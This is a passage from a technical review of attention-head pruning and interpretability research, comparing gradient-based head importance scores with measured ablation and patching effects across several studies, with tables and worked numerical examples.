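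Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, pruned heads at random and then trained the pruned model further. A translation model with 144 heads lost at most 0.15 BLEU with 60% of its heads pruned. They also compared keeping the layers identified as important in earlier research with pruning those layers first. Keeping them gave the higher score at three of five pruning levels, and the differences were at most 0.4 BLEU.

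"Importance" in this study refers to a head's location or role, not to $I_h$, so the weak link in the title is not evidence against gradient scores. The further training also changes which kind of importance is being measured. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods (2023)* distinguishes a head's importance when the other heads stay fixed from its importance when they can adapt. Michel and colleagues measured the fixed kind, as do single ablations. Budhraja and colleagues let the remaining heads adapt, as do methods that learn the gates during training.

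The further training matters more than the choice of heads, judging by a rough comparison with *Entropy Meets Importance*, which pruned BERT models already fine-tuned for each task, apparently without training them again. These are accuracies with half of the heads removed:

| Task | Random, no further training | Lowest $I_h$ first, no further training | Random, then further training |
|---|---|---|---|
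| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 67.3 | 78.7 | 83.0 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 66.3 | 85.9 | 90.9 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 67.5 | 82.7 | 90.0 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 78.7 | 87.3 | 92.0 |

The last column comes from Budhraja and colleagues, who started from their own fine-tuned models. Without further training, $I_h$ was far better than chance. But random pruning followed by ten epochs of training beat it on all four tasks.

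Researchers also disagree about where the expendable heads are. Budhraja and colleagues found no consistent difference between emptying BERT's top layers and its bottom layers, but emptying the middle layers was worse than emptying the same number of layers at the two ends in 14 of 16 comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found the highest gradient scores in OPT-66B's intermediate layers. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling (2025)* argues that heads in higher layers matter less, because the vectors for different tokens become so similar there that attention spreads almost evenly. Location therefore seems a poor substitute for scoring each model's heads.

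### Stale scores

After the first removals, scores from the intact network may be out of date. In the duplicate pair, removing one head makes the other indispensable, and its slope towards removal rises from 0 to 1. In the product pair, removing one head makes the other useless, and its slope falls from 1 to 0. A program that recomputes the scores would keep the survivor in the first case and discard it in the second. (The first function has a corner exactly at the new setting, so software might return either 0 or 1 there. A smoothed version would give something in between.)

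Michel and colleagues call their procedure iterative, but they appear to have computed $I_h$ only once. Their paper describes sorting all the heads and then removing them in order, and their later blog post explains that "10% pruned" means removing the 10% of heads with the lowest $I_h$. Bansal and colleagues also used a fixed order. However, Hugging Face's example script, which is based on the 2019 paper, recomputes the scores after each round of masking. Results attributed to Michel and colleagues' method can therefore come from either procedure.

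Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, recompute after every single removal. Their score is not a gate derivative. They take the gradients of the size of the model's output with respect to the head's query, key and value weights, compute the norm of each, and multiply the three norms together. They then remove the lowest-scoring head and start again. The table gives their main results, with the number of removed heads worked out from the parameter counts they report:

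| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 117 of 144 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| ALBERT | 3 of 12, each shared by 12 layers | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa | 245 of 384 | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 105 of 144 | 99.7% | 91.0% |

The method retained more accuracy than a fixed ranking by attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention, and generally more than random pruning. Removing the highest-scoring heads first made accuracy collapse quickly, so the score is informative about importance.

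But Guo and Sheridan did not test $I_h$ or a version of their own score computed once and held fixed, so their experiments can't separate the benefit of recomputing from the benefit of using their particular score. The experiments do show that removing one BERT head changes the query gradients elsewhere in the network. Such changes are necessary for scores to go stale, but not sufficient, because gradients can change a lot without changing the ranking of the heads.

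This score is low for a head that puts nearly all its attention on one token, even if the gradient for the value weights is large. The gradients for the query and key weights pass back through the head's own softmax, which makes them close to zero for such a head, and the score multiplies the gradient norms together. $I_h$ avoids this problem because the gate derivative does not pass back through that softmax.

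Recomputing gradient scores also loses much of their computational advantage. Rescoring BERT before each of 144 removals takes the equivalent of 432 forward passes per batch, compared with 145 for ablating each head once. Repeating the ablations after every removal would still take far more computation, at more than 10,000 passes. Rescoring only after each 10% of heads is removed would reduce the gradient method's total to the equivalent of about 30 passes.

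### Adding attention entropy

*Entropy Meets Importance* keeps $I_h$ and adds a second term. If a head gives token $i$ an attention weight $p_i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is low for a head that focuses on a few tokens and high for one that spreads its attention. The combined score, with both quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across heads, is

$$\alpha\,\widehat{I}_h + (1-\alpha)(1-\widehat{\text{entropy}}_h)$$

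so that focused heads get extra protection. The motivation came from a sentiment task, where pruning by $I_h$ removed some heads that concentrated on the words carrying the sentiment, and accuracy then fell sharply.

Averaged over eight language tasks, BERT scored as follows:

| Heads removed | Random | $I_h$ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 10% | 85.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
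| 30% | 79.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

With 50% of heads pruned, $I_h$ was 9.7 points better than random pruning, and adding entropy gained another 1.9. More than half of that 1.9-point gain came from CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, where the result rose from 59.5 to 68.5. This rise is also the source of the paper's headline improvement of 15.2%. On four of the other seven tasks, the results with and without entropy were within 0.3 points of each other.

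The differences were larger in some other models. After 20% of the heads were removed from an image classifier, its accuracy was 55.2% with pruning by $I_h$ and about 1.5 times that with pruning by the combined score. In the language model Llama 2 7B, the combined score improved average accuracy by up to 10.5% relative to $I_h$. But in a model that answers questions about images, the combined score did slightly worse than $I_h$ at the lightest pruning level.

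The researchers tuned $\alpha$ for each task and pruning level, which gave the combined score an advantage in these tests. Values of $\alpha$ close to 1 give almost exactly the same ranking as $I_h$, so with enough tuning the combined score should rarely do much worse than $I_h$ on the data used for tuning.

Entropy does not account for interactions between heads either. The paper proves that pruning the heads with the lowest combined scores is optimal, but only for an objective defined as the sum of the removed heads' scores. If two heads duplicate each other and both spread their attention widely, minimizing this objective could still remove both. The paper also derives an upper limit on the damage from removing a set of heads, which is the sum of their $I_h$ scores plus a term that grows with the squared size of their outputs. The second term accounts for interactions by assuming the worst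 case, but ranking heads by $I_h$ leaves it out.

The $I_h$ baseline may also have been weaker than the original method. *Entropy Meets Importance* defines it without normalising scores within each layer and describes it as treating all layers alike. On CoLA, the baseline removed heads mainly from BERT's lower layers, while the combined score removed heads from across the network. Normalising $I_h$ within each layer also tends to spread removals. The main comparisons don't include a normalised $I_h$, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from entropy.

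## How closely do gradient estimates match measured effects in language models?

Pruning experiments test only whether a ranking picks a good set of heads to remove, so they don't show how close each gradient estimate is to the effect it predicts. Researchers have compared the two directly in language models, but mostly with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its value on another prompt instead of with zeros. The results range from almost perfect correlation to no detectable correlation. Some of this variation comes from differences in the model, task, component and measure of agreement.

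### A weak correlation and a well-recovered circuit

Syed and colleagues estimated the effects of patching edges, the connections between components. Patching an edge changes what one component receives from an earlier component, while the other later components still receive the earlier component's original output. They compared the estimates with measured effects on one task, completing the description of a Python function's arguments, which they chose because it uses a small model. The metric was the model's score for the right answer minus its score for wrong ones.

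A straight-line fit explained only 27% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.27$). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, and Syed and colleagues conclude that the estimates make edges look about twice as important as they are, but the slope doesn't support this. In an ordinary straight-line fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio is $0.531/0.52$, or about 1.02, which means the estimates and the measured effects have almost the same spread. The line is shallow because the points scatter widely around it, whereas a uniform doubling would have given a high $R^2$.

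The outlying edges that Syed and colleagues examined all start at the embeddings, the token and position vectors that enter the first layer. When they gradually changed one of these edges from its original value to its corrupted one, the metric rose quickly and then levelled off, so the slope at the start overestimated the total change. They suggest that mixtures of two embeddings are inputs the model never normally receives, and they say that edges between other components don't show this curve. A head gate never acts on an embedding edge, so the $R^2$ of 0.27 may overstate the disagreement for heads, but Syed and colleagues don't give an $R^2$ without those edges.

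The same kind of estimate was good at recovering circuits, the sets of components and edges responsible for a behaviour. Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the largest absolute estimates and compared them with circuits other researchers had already found for three tasks. On two of the three, the gradient ranking separated circuit edges from other edges better than a search method that actually patches edges and discards those with little effect. In the task of identifying which of two people receives something, only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

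A made-up example with ten edges shows how both results can hold:

| Edge | Measured effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Seven others | 0 | 0 |

The $R^2$ here is only 0.09, but the three edges with the highest estimates are exactly the three that matter. Recovering a circuit only requires its edges to have higher estimates than the rest, even if those estimates are inaccurate or rank the circuit's edges in the wrong order.

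The two tests also differ in whether the estimates are compared with published circuits or with measured patching effects. The circuits come from other researchers' analyses, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. An estimate can match the circuits well even if it matches the measured effects badly, so good circuit recovery is weak evidence that the gradient predicts the size of an intervention's effect.

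Results for edges don't convert simply into results for gates. To first order, the estimates for all the edges leaving a head add up to the estimate for the whole head, but errors on separate edges may cancel or accumulate in that sum.

### High Pearson, moderate Spearman

Gradient estimates correlated far more strongly with measured effects in a much larger model. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested whether heads whose activity resembles human brain recordings also matter for the model's answers. The model had to continue an abstract pattern, such as three copies of a word, a different word, and three more copies of the first. On prompts with the pattern scrambled, the researchers replaced one head's output at the last token with its average output on intact prompts, then measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.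 They compared these measured effects with gradient estimates on the same prompts in Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model with 5,120 heads.

The Pearson correlation between gradient estimates and measured effects was 0.983, and the Spearman correlation was 0.60. Of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects, 19 were also in the top 20 by gradient estimate. The overlap was 90% for the top 50 and 91% for the top 150.

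Pearson's correlation uses the heads' values, so a few heads with very large effects can determine it almost entirely, whereas Spearman's uses only ranks, so negligible heads count as much as important ones. Suppose two strong heads have measured effects of 10 and 8 and gradient estimates of 9 and 8. Eight weak heads have measured effects of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, and their estimates are the same values in reverse order. The Pearson correlation is 0.99 and the Spearman correlation is −0.02, although the top two heads are the same in both lists.

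Llama-3.1-70B probably has a milder version of this pattern, with a few strong heads and thousands that do very little on this task. Similarly, Pinier and colleagues accept the estimate for selecting the strongest heads but warn that the complete rankings are not interchangeable and that a check on one model doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on others.

For someone looking for the 20 heads behind a behaviour, the relevant figure is the top-20 overlap, and 95% is very good, since two random sets of 20 heads would share only 0.08 heads on average. Someone pruning a model removes heads from the bottom of the list, which the top-20 overlap doesn't measure. Misordering heads that do almost nothing would do the pruned model little harm, but removing one important head ranked near the bottom could do a lot, and a high Pearson correlation doesn't rule out such a head. As with the image networks,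 a high correlation also doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size.

Pinier and colleagues also removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, starting with the highest-ranked. They did this in 17 models, ranking heads by measured effects in Llama-3.1-70B and by gradient estimates in the other 16. On average, removing the top 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy by 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number at random. The random sets were not matched by layer, so part of the difference may come from which layers the heads were in. Still, heads that ranked high on estimates made for patching also mattered under zero ablation.

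The Llama comparison tests gate derivatives only indirectly, because it changes the attention head's output in a different way from a gate. It takes the gradient on the scrambled prompt and moves the head's output towards an average, at the last token only. A gate starts from the intact network and shrinks the head's output to zero at every token.

### Fourteen combinations of model and task

*When Attribution Patching Lies* is broader, with fourteen combinations of model and task. The six models range from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B, with 9 billion. The first task uses the two-person sentences described earlier, with the names swapped to make the contrasting prompt. In the second, the model must choose a later year to complete a phrase about a war that began in a given year. In the third, the model must supply simple facts. The contrasting prompts for the second and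 third tasks replace one token with a random one. The metric for every task is the log-probability of the correct next token.

The main error measure is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of measured effects. This error was 15–22% for names, 7–44% for years and 42–69% for facts. The task mattered more than the size of the model. Errors on the name task differed by less than eight percentage points across five models, the largest of which was an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In all four models tested on both facts and another task, the error was largest for facts.

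The lowest error, 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B on years, is doubtful. The task requires patching a single token that stands for a two-digit number, but according to a footnote, Gemma splits such numbers into several tokens. The paper leaves this entry blank for most other methods but reports an error for the plain gradient. Excluding the 7.4% figure, the lowest error is 14.8%.

These percentages are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give a baseline. Suppose one head has an effect of 1, four have effects of 0.2 and the rest have none. Estimating zero for every head would then give an average error of 0.36 on the top five, or 36% of the range, so a method with a 36% error could be no better than that. If all five effects were close to 1, estimating zero would give an error of nearly 100%, and 36% would be a considerable improvement.

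Gradient estimates are more accurate for most heads than for the top five. For Pythia-410M on facts, the median relative error was 4.1% over all heads and prompts, compared with 68.7% for the top five. The two figures have different denominators, but a gap this large suggests that the errors are concentrated in the heads with the largest effects. The bound derived earlier is consistent with this, since long output vectors tend to produce larger relative errors.

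Larger components also had larger errors. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median error was 5.4% for heads and 45.6% for the full output of an MLP layer. In Pythia-410M, it was 45.4% for the whole residual stream. The smallest components were features, which are single directions in the residual stream identified by a separately trained network. For about 2,500 features at each of two GPT-2 layers, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was above 0.999. Agreement for one kind of component can therefore be a poor guide to agreement for another, even in the same model.

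For ranking, the paper reports Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.35 means that about 68% of pairs agree, and a τ of 0.72 means that about 86% do. The table sets τ beside the overlap of the top five heads and the error on the top five:

| Model and task | Kendall's τ, all heads | Top-5 overlap | Top-5 error |
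|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 0.72 | 47% | 52% |
| GPT-2, years | 0.69 | 70% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 0.65 | 87% | 17% |
| Pythia-410M, years | 0.58 | 74% | 36% |
| GPT-2, names | 0.57 | 88% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 0.41 | 78% | 20% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 0.35 | 82% | 22% |

Of the seven cases, Gemma-2-2B on facts has the best overall ranking, but also the worst overlap and the largest error. Pythia-410M on names has the worst overall ranking, but its gradient estimates correctly identify most of the top five heads. Overall ranking and overlap can differ this much because few of the pairs that τ counts include an important head. In Gemma-2-2B, 208 heads form 21,528 pairs, and fewer than 5% of them include one of the top five. Overlap also appears to be computed on each prompt and then averaged, whereas τ compares rankings already averaged over prompts. Averaging can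 produce a good ranking even when the estimates are unreliable on each prompt.

Kendall's τ is usually lower than Spearman's correlation on the same data. For normally distributed data, the Spearman correlation of 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B corresponds to a τ of about 0.42, almost the same as the 0.41 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different tasks and interventions but may have found similar agreement across all heads.

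A gradient ranking can overlap heavily with the measured ranking and still miss an important head. For GPT-2 on names, averaged over 50 prompts, the gradient and measured rankings shared 8 of their top 10 heads, 14 of their top 15, 19 of their top 20 and 25 of their top 26. The one head missing from the gradient's top 15, 20 and 26 must be head 11 in layer 4, the misranked head described earlier, which the gradient ranked 27th. A researcher who kept the gradient's top 20 would have had 19 of the 20 strongest heads but missed the seventh strongest.

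### Replacing a head with zeros

The comparisons closest to a gate are in the paper's appendix. As a robustness check, it repeats the measurements with what it calls zero corruption, most naturally read as replacing the component's output with zeros. It also includes runs that take the replacement from an unrelated prompt. These are the median relative errors:

| Model and task | Zeros | Output from another prompt |
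|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, earlier check | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-2, names | 13.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 9.4% | 13.3% |

For a whole head at all token positions, the estimate in the first column is the gate derivative. The metric is the log-probability of the correct token, so its derivative has the opposite sign from the loss derivative, but the relative error is the same.

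The gradient estimates had larger errors for zero ablation than for patching in four of the five comparisons. The difference was usually small, but in GPT-2 the error was 2.7 times as large. An estimate that is accurate for patching may therefore be inaccurate for ablation, even for the same model and task. Adding the curvature term removed between 50% and 88% of the zero-ablation error, so most of that error comes from curvature, which the gradient alone doesn't capture.

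A median error of 9–19% is fairly good for a method that needs only one backward pass. But half of the cases have larger errors, and the paper reports neither a ranking nor a top-five error for these runs. The strongest heads could have much larger errors, as they did in the factual runs on Pythia-410M, where the median was also low. The figures support using gate derivatives for typical heads, but don't show how well the derivatives work for the few heads that matter most.

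### Flagging unreliable estimates

The ratio introduced earlier, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, is meant to show which estimates to distrust. The paper calls it a reliability score, although a high value means low reliability. Across 3,600 heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, the Spearman correlation between the score and the actual relative error was 0.48.

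The paper also uses the score to detect bad estimates, meaning those with errors above 50%, and reports an area under the curve of 0.70. This is the chance that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would give 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

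For 1,000 components, these rates imply about 162 bad estimates. The score would flag 400 estimates, of which 144 would be bad and 256 would be fine, and it would miss the other 18 bad ones. The score is useful for deciding which components to measure directly, if 400 measurements are feasible, but a flag alone is not a good reason to reject an estimate because most flagged estimates would be fine.

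The score performs much better when components with small effects are excluded. When the paper split components into four groups by the size of the measured effect, the area under the curve was above 0.97 in every group except the lowest. The same was true when it split them by the size of the change in activation. One likely reason is that the estimate is the denominator of the ratio, so an estimate near zero can make the ratio huge even when the error is too small to matter.

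The number of components a threshold will flag is harder to predict. In another appendix, the same threshold of 0.3 flags 7.0% of the components in Pythia-410M, compared with 40% in the main test. A different mix of heads and neurons might explain this, since neurons patched before their activation function have much larger errors, but the paper gives no explanation.

The score uses the curvature of the whole network. To support this choice, the paper reports that correcting neuron estimates with local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. However, its formula for the local correction, $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, omits the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, as its comparison of curvatures did. The result therefore doesn't show that a correctly scaled local correction would fail.

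### A robot model with no detectable agreement

Two models that control robots, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, gave opposite results in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026). Both models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions, for example by substituting synonyms, reversing directions or deleting the text. They then patched the attention output of one layer at a time in the part of the model that generates movements. The metric was the model's training loss, a squared error between the predicted and correct outputs.

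For GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972 with the measured effects. For π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, and neither was statistically significant. The p-values imply about 60 data points for π0.5. If these were independent, the true Pearson correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3, so any relationship is probably weak.

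Some of the π0.5 estimates had the wrong sign. When the directions in the instruction were reversed, the gradient estimates in four layers were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were roughly −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the Spearman correlation to 0.25, which was still not significant, and barely changed the Pearson correlation. The poor match is therefore not limited to this type of instruction.

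Wulff and Cangelosi suggest saturation or a threshold effect but don't test for either. The squared-error metric can flatten the slope, as it did for Mozer and Smolensky, but the researchers used it for both models, so it can't explain the difference alone. The models also receive language differently, since the movement generator of π0.5 shares attention layers with the language model, whereas GR00T N1.7 has separate layers for reading the language model's output. Numerical precision may also contribute, because the researchers ran each model at its released precision and rounding can distort very small gradients.

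The π0.5 result is poor evidence about the error for single heads, because a complete attention layer is much larger than a head and larger components had much larger errors in the Qwen and Pythia comparisons. Gradient estimates can still work for large components, as they did in GR00T N1.7. The difference between the two models is a good reason to compare the estimates with a sample of measured effects before relying on them in an unfamiliar model.

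### Changing where a head attends

A head can also matter because of which tokens it attends to. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) forced a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word, such as the noun that a pronoun refers to. They then measured whether the model got better at preferring a correct translation to one with a single wrong word. As a substitute that needs less computation, they used the gradient of a loss with respect to the head's attention weight on the chosen word.

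They judged the gradient mainly by average precision. To compute it, they went down the gradient ranking and, at each head that actually improved accuracy, recorded the share of heads up to and including that one that did. Average precision is the mean of these shares, and it equals 1 for a perfect ranking. With the loss that worked best overall, average precision was between 0.45 and 0.68 in seven settings, covering four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

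The choice of loss greatly affected the results. With the ordinary loss, minus the log-probability of the correct word, average precision was below 0.04 in six of the seven settings. This loss falls whenever the correct word gains probability from any other word in the vocabulary, but the accuracy test only compares the correct translation with specific wrong ones. The gradient was therefore predicting a different quantity from the one Maka and colleagues measured. Researchers often compute head importance scores with this same loss and then compare them with changes in accuracy.

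The better loss compares the correct word with the wrong alternatives and includes only examples that the model gets wrong, which are the only ones where an intervention can raise accuracy. But changing a head can also make a correct answer wrong, and this loss has no gradient on examples that the model gets right. It is therefore suited to finding improvements, while researchers usually use ablation to look for damage.

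For three heads, Maka and colleagues recomputed the gradients as they raised the forced attention from 1% to 99%. The gradients on individual examples fluctuated and even changed sign, but their averages over the dataset changed steadily in one direction. Averaging signed gradients can therefore smooth out erratic behaviour on single examples. This doesn't apply to $I_h$ in the same way, because it takes the absolute value before averaging.

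They also tried the method on the two-person sentences. EuroLLM 1.7B, a European model that can translate, got 99.9% of these right. That left almost no room for accuracy to improve, so they measured the gap between the model's scores for the two names instead and matched the loss to it. The gradient estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.67 and a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the measured effects. The gap started at 5.26, and all 37 changes that widened it by more than 0.60 were in the top 3% of the gradient ranking.

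The published score omits two parts of a first-order estimate of this intervention. One is the size of the step, which is 0.99 minus the current attention weight, so a weight already at 0.90 can rise by only 0.09. The other is the attention that the other tokens lose. The correlations might be higher if the score included both. Even then, the head stays active during the intervention, so this comparison is the least like closing a gate.

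The table lists the comparisons from most to least like zeroing a head gate.

| Study | Component | Intervention | Metric | Model | Agreement | Difference from zeroing a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Attribution Patching Lies*, zero runs | Head | Replace output with zeros | Log-probability of correct token | GPT-2, Pythia-410M and 1B, Gemma-2-2B | Median error 9–19% | Almost none, but no ranking |
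| *When Attribution Patching Lies*, main runs | Head | Replace output with that from a contrasting prompt | Log-probability of correct token | Six models, 124M–9B | Top-5 error 7–69%; τ 0.35–0.72 in seven combinations | Different step |
| Pinier and colleagues | Head, last token only | Restore average output in a scrambled prompt | Probability of correct answer | Llama-3.1-70B | Pearson 0.983; Spearman 0.60; top-20 overlap 95% | Different step, starting point and positions |
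| Syed and colleagues | Edge | Replace with value from a corrupted prompt | Score gap between answers | Small docstring model | $R^2$ 0.27 | Part of a head's effect; includes embeddings |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | Attention output of a whole layer | Restore output from the original instruction | Squared-error training loss | GR00T N1.7; π0.5 | Pearson 0.946; 0.089 | All heads in a layer at once |
| Maka and colleagues, translation | One head's attention to a chosen word | Force attention to 99% | Accuracy | Four models, 1B–9B | Average precision 0.45–0.68 | Redirects the head without removing it |
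| Maka and colleagues, names | One head's attention to a chosen word | Force attention to 99% | Score gap between names | EuroLLM 1.7B | Pearson 0.67; Spearman 0.69 | Redirects the head without removing it |

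## When is the ablation itself a poor yardstick?

A head has no single measured effect, although the comparisons so far have treated the measured effect as the right answer and the gradient as an estimate of it. The result depends on what the researcher replaces the head's output with, where in the code the replacement happens, which metric the researcher uses to measure the damage, and how later layers react.

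### What takes the head's place

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another, randomly chosen input. The choice matters most for a head that writes nearly the same vector whatever the input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (Bhargav and Gu, 2024) cites Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Later layers have learned to work with the extra 100, so zero ablation can badly damage the predictions even though the head supplies no information about the input. Mean ablation leaves the 100 in place and so has no effect.

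Bhargav and Gu suspected that there were heads of this kind in a small three-layer transformer they had trained to continue number sequences. When they mean-ablated the heads of the middle layer, the squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and they concluded that those heads' outputs depend little on the input. These figures are so heavily rounded that the true increase could be anything from almost nothing to fivefold.

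Whether a head's constant average output should count towards its importance depends on the purpose. Deleting the head's weights without replacing them gives the zero-ablated network. But keeping the average output as a bias takes almost no computation and gives the mean-ablated network.

### A matching estimate for each replacement

The attribution-patching formula works for any replacement. With $a$ for the head's output, $r$ for the replacement and $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $a$, it gives $(r-a)^{\top}g$:

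| Replacement | First-order estimate |
|---|---|
| Zeros | $-a^{\top}g$, which is minus the gate derivative |
| Average output $\mu$ | $(\mu-a)^{\top}g$ |
| Output $a'$ on another input | $(a'-a)^{\top}g$ |
| A fitted constant $a^*$ | $(a^*-a)^{\top}g$ |

The resample estimate, averaged over random draws of $a'$, equals the mean-ablation estimate, so any difference between the expected effects of the two ablations comes from curvature. Suppose a head writes 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the loss is the squared change in its output. Mean ablation writes 0 and raises the loss by 1 on every input. Resample ablation leaves the loss unchanged on half of the draws and raises it by 4 on the rest, for an average increase of 2.

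The gate derivative matches only zero ablation. Checking it against mean ablation mixes two disagreements:

$$\Delta_{\text{mean}} - (-a^{\top}g) = \left[\Delta_{\text{mean}} - (\mu-a)^{\top}g\right] + \mu^{\top}g$$

The bracket is the error of the straight-line approximation. The last term is the first-order difference between the two interventions, and it remains even if the loss is perfectly linear. Suppose a head writes 11 along some direction, with an average of 10, and the loss has a slope of −0.1 in that direction. The gate derivative predicts that removing the head will raise the loss by 1.1, while the same slope gives an estimate of 0.1 for mean ablation. If mean ablation actually raises the loss by 0.13, the gate estimate is too high by 0.97. The difference between removal and mean ablation makes it 1.00 too high, and the error of the straight-line approximation offsets this by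 0.03.

A head that always writes the same vector $c$ has a mean-ablation effect of zero on every example. Its importance score $I_h$ is the average of $|c^{\top}g|$, which is positive unless the gradient is always perpendicular to $c$. Pruning by $I_h$ can therefore keep a head that a bias could replace without changing the model's output.

### The best constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information that the head's output carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the information that the replacement carries instead, either because it points to a different input or because it is inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations.

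They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. It normally gives the right label a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.01. Without the component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label 50%, for a loss of 0.69. Resample ablation inserts the other input's value half of the time, and in those cases the classifier gives the right label only 1%, for a loss of 4.61. Averaged over both kinds of draw, the loss is 2.31, and most of the increase comes from spoofing the classifier with the wrong value rather than from removing information.

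Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by replacing the head's output with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because the average damage from random replacements can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. The mean is the best constant if the later computation is linear in the head's output, the linear map doesn't vary with that output, and the loss is a squared distance. Transformers are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

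Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2's 144 heads and 12 MLPs, using the two-person sentences. They also included a counterfactual ablation, which replaces each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the ablated model's predictions were from the intact model's.

| Replacement | Mean effect | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this one (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
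|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output on another input | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average output | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual output | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about nine-tenths of the zero-ablation effect disappears when a better constant replaces zero. The choice of ablation also changes how components rank. Zero ablation has a rank correlation of 0.59 with counterfactual ablation, almost the same as the 0.60 between gradient estimates and measured effects in Llama-3.1-70B. The two figures come from different models, tasks and components, but switching from one ablation to another can evidently reorder components about as much as switching from ablation to a gradient estimate.

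These figures can't test a gradient score directly because they measure KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. That divergence is never negative and is zero for the intact model, so its gradient there is zero, and so is every first-order estimate. A gradient test needs a different metric, such as the log-probability of the right answer.

Li and Janson attribute all the damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing, since the best constant carries no information about the particular input. But a constant fitted to one task can carry information about that task. If a head raises the scores of names in general on every sentence in the task, the best constant can do the same, and so can the mean over the same prompts. That contribution is then left out of the head's measured importance, although it might count for a great deal on ordinary text.

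Fitting the constants also takes computation. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) starts from the mean and trains each component's constant for up to 1,000 steps, with 20 examples per step, then uses these constants as replacement activations in circuit discovery. Once $a^*$ is available, a gradient estimate towards it takes no more computation than one towards zero, but fitting $a^*$ has already used the computation that the gradient estimate would save.

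### Mixed channels and a metric with no room to fall

An ablation can also remove the wrong thing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited existing code and found a hook (a function that alters activations during a forward pass) that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's final output. Like the gates of Lu and colleagues, the hook acted after the output matrix had mixed the heads. The correct hook zeroes the head's slice of the input to that matrix.

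Huang compared the two hooks on GPT-2 small with a copying task. Each prompt contains four common words and a full stop, then repeats the first three words, and the model has to predict the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two hooks had a Pearson correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Two lists drawn at random would have none in common about 84% of the time, so the misplaced hook did no better than chance at finding important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no heads in common.

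If the ablation hook and the gate are in the same wrong place, comparing gradients with ablations wouldn't reveal the error, because the gradient could still predict the effect of removing mixed channels quite accurately.

The metric can also hide an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On copying, its accuracy was 99.5%, but the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Removing a head could lower that probability considerably without making another word more likely than the right one. Log-probability can fall in both cases, so Huang used it for all later tests.

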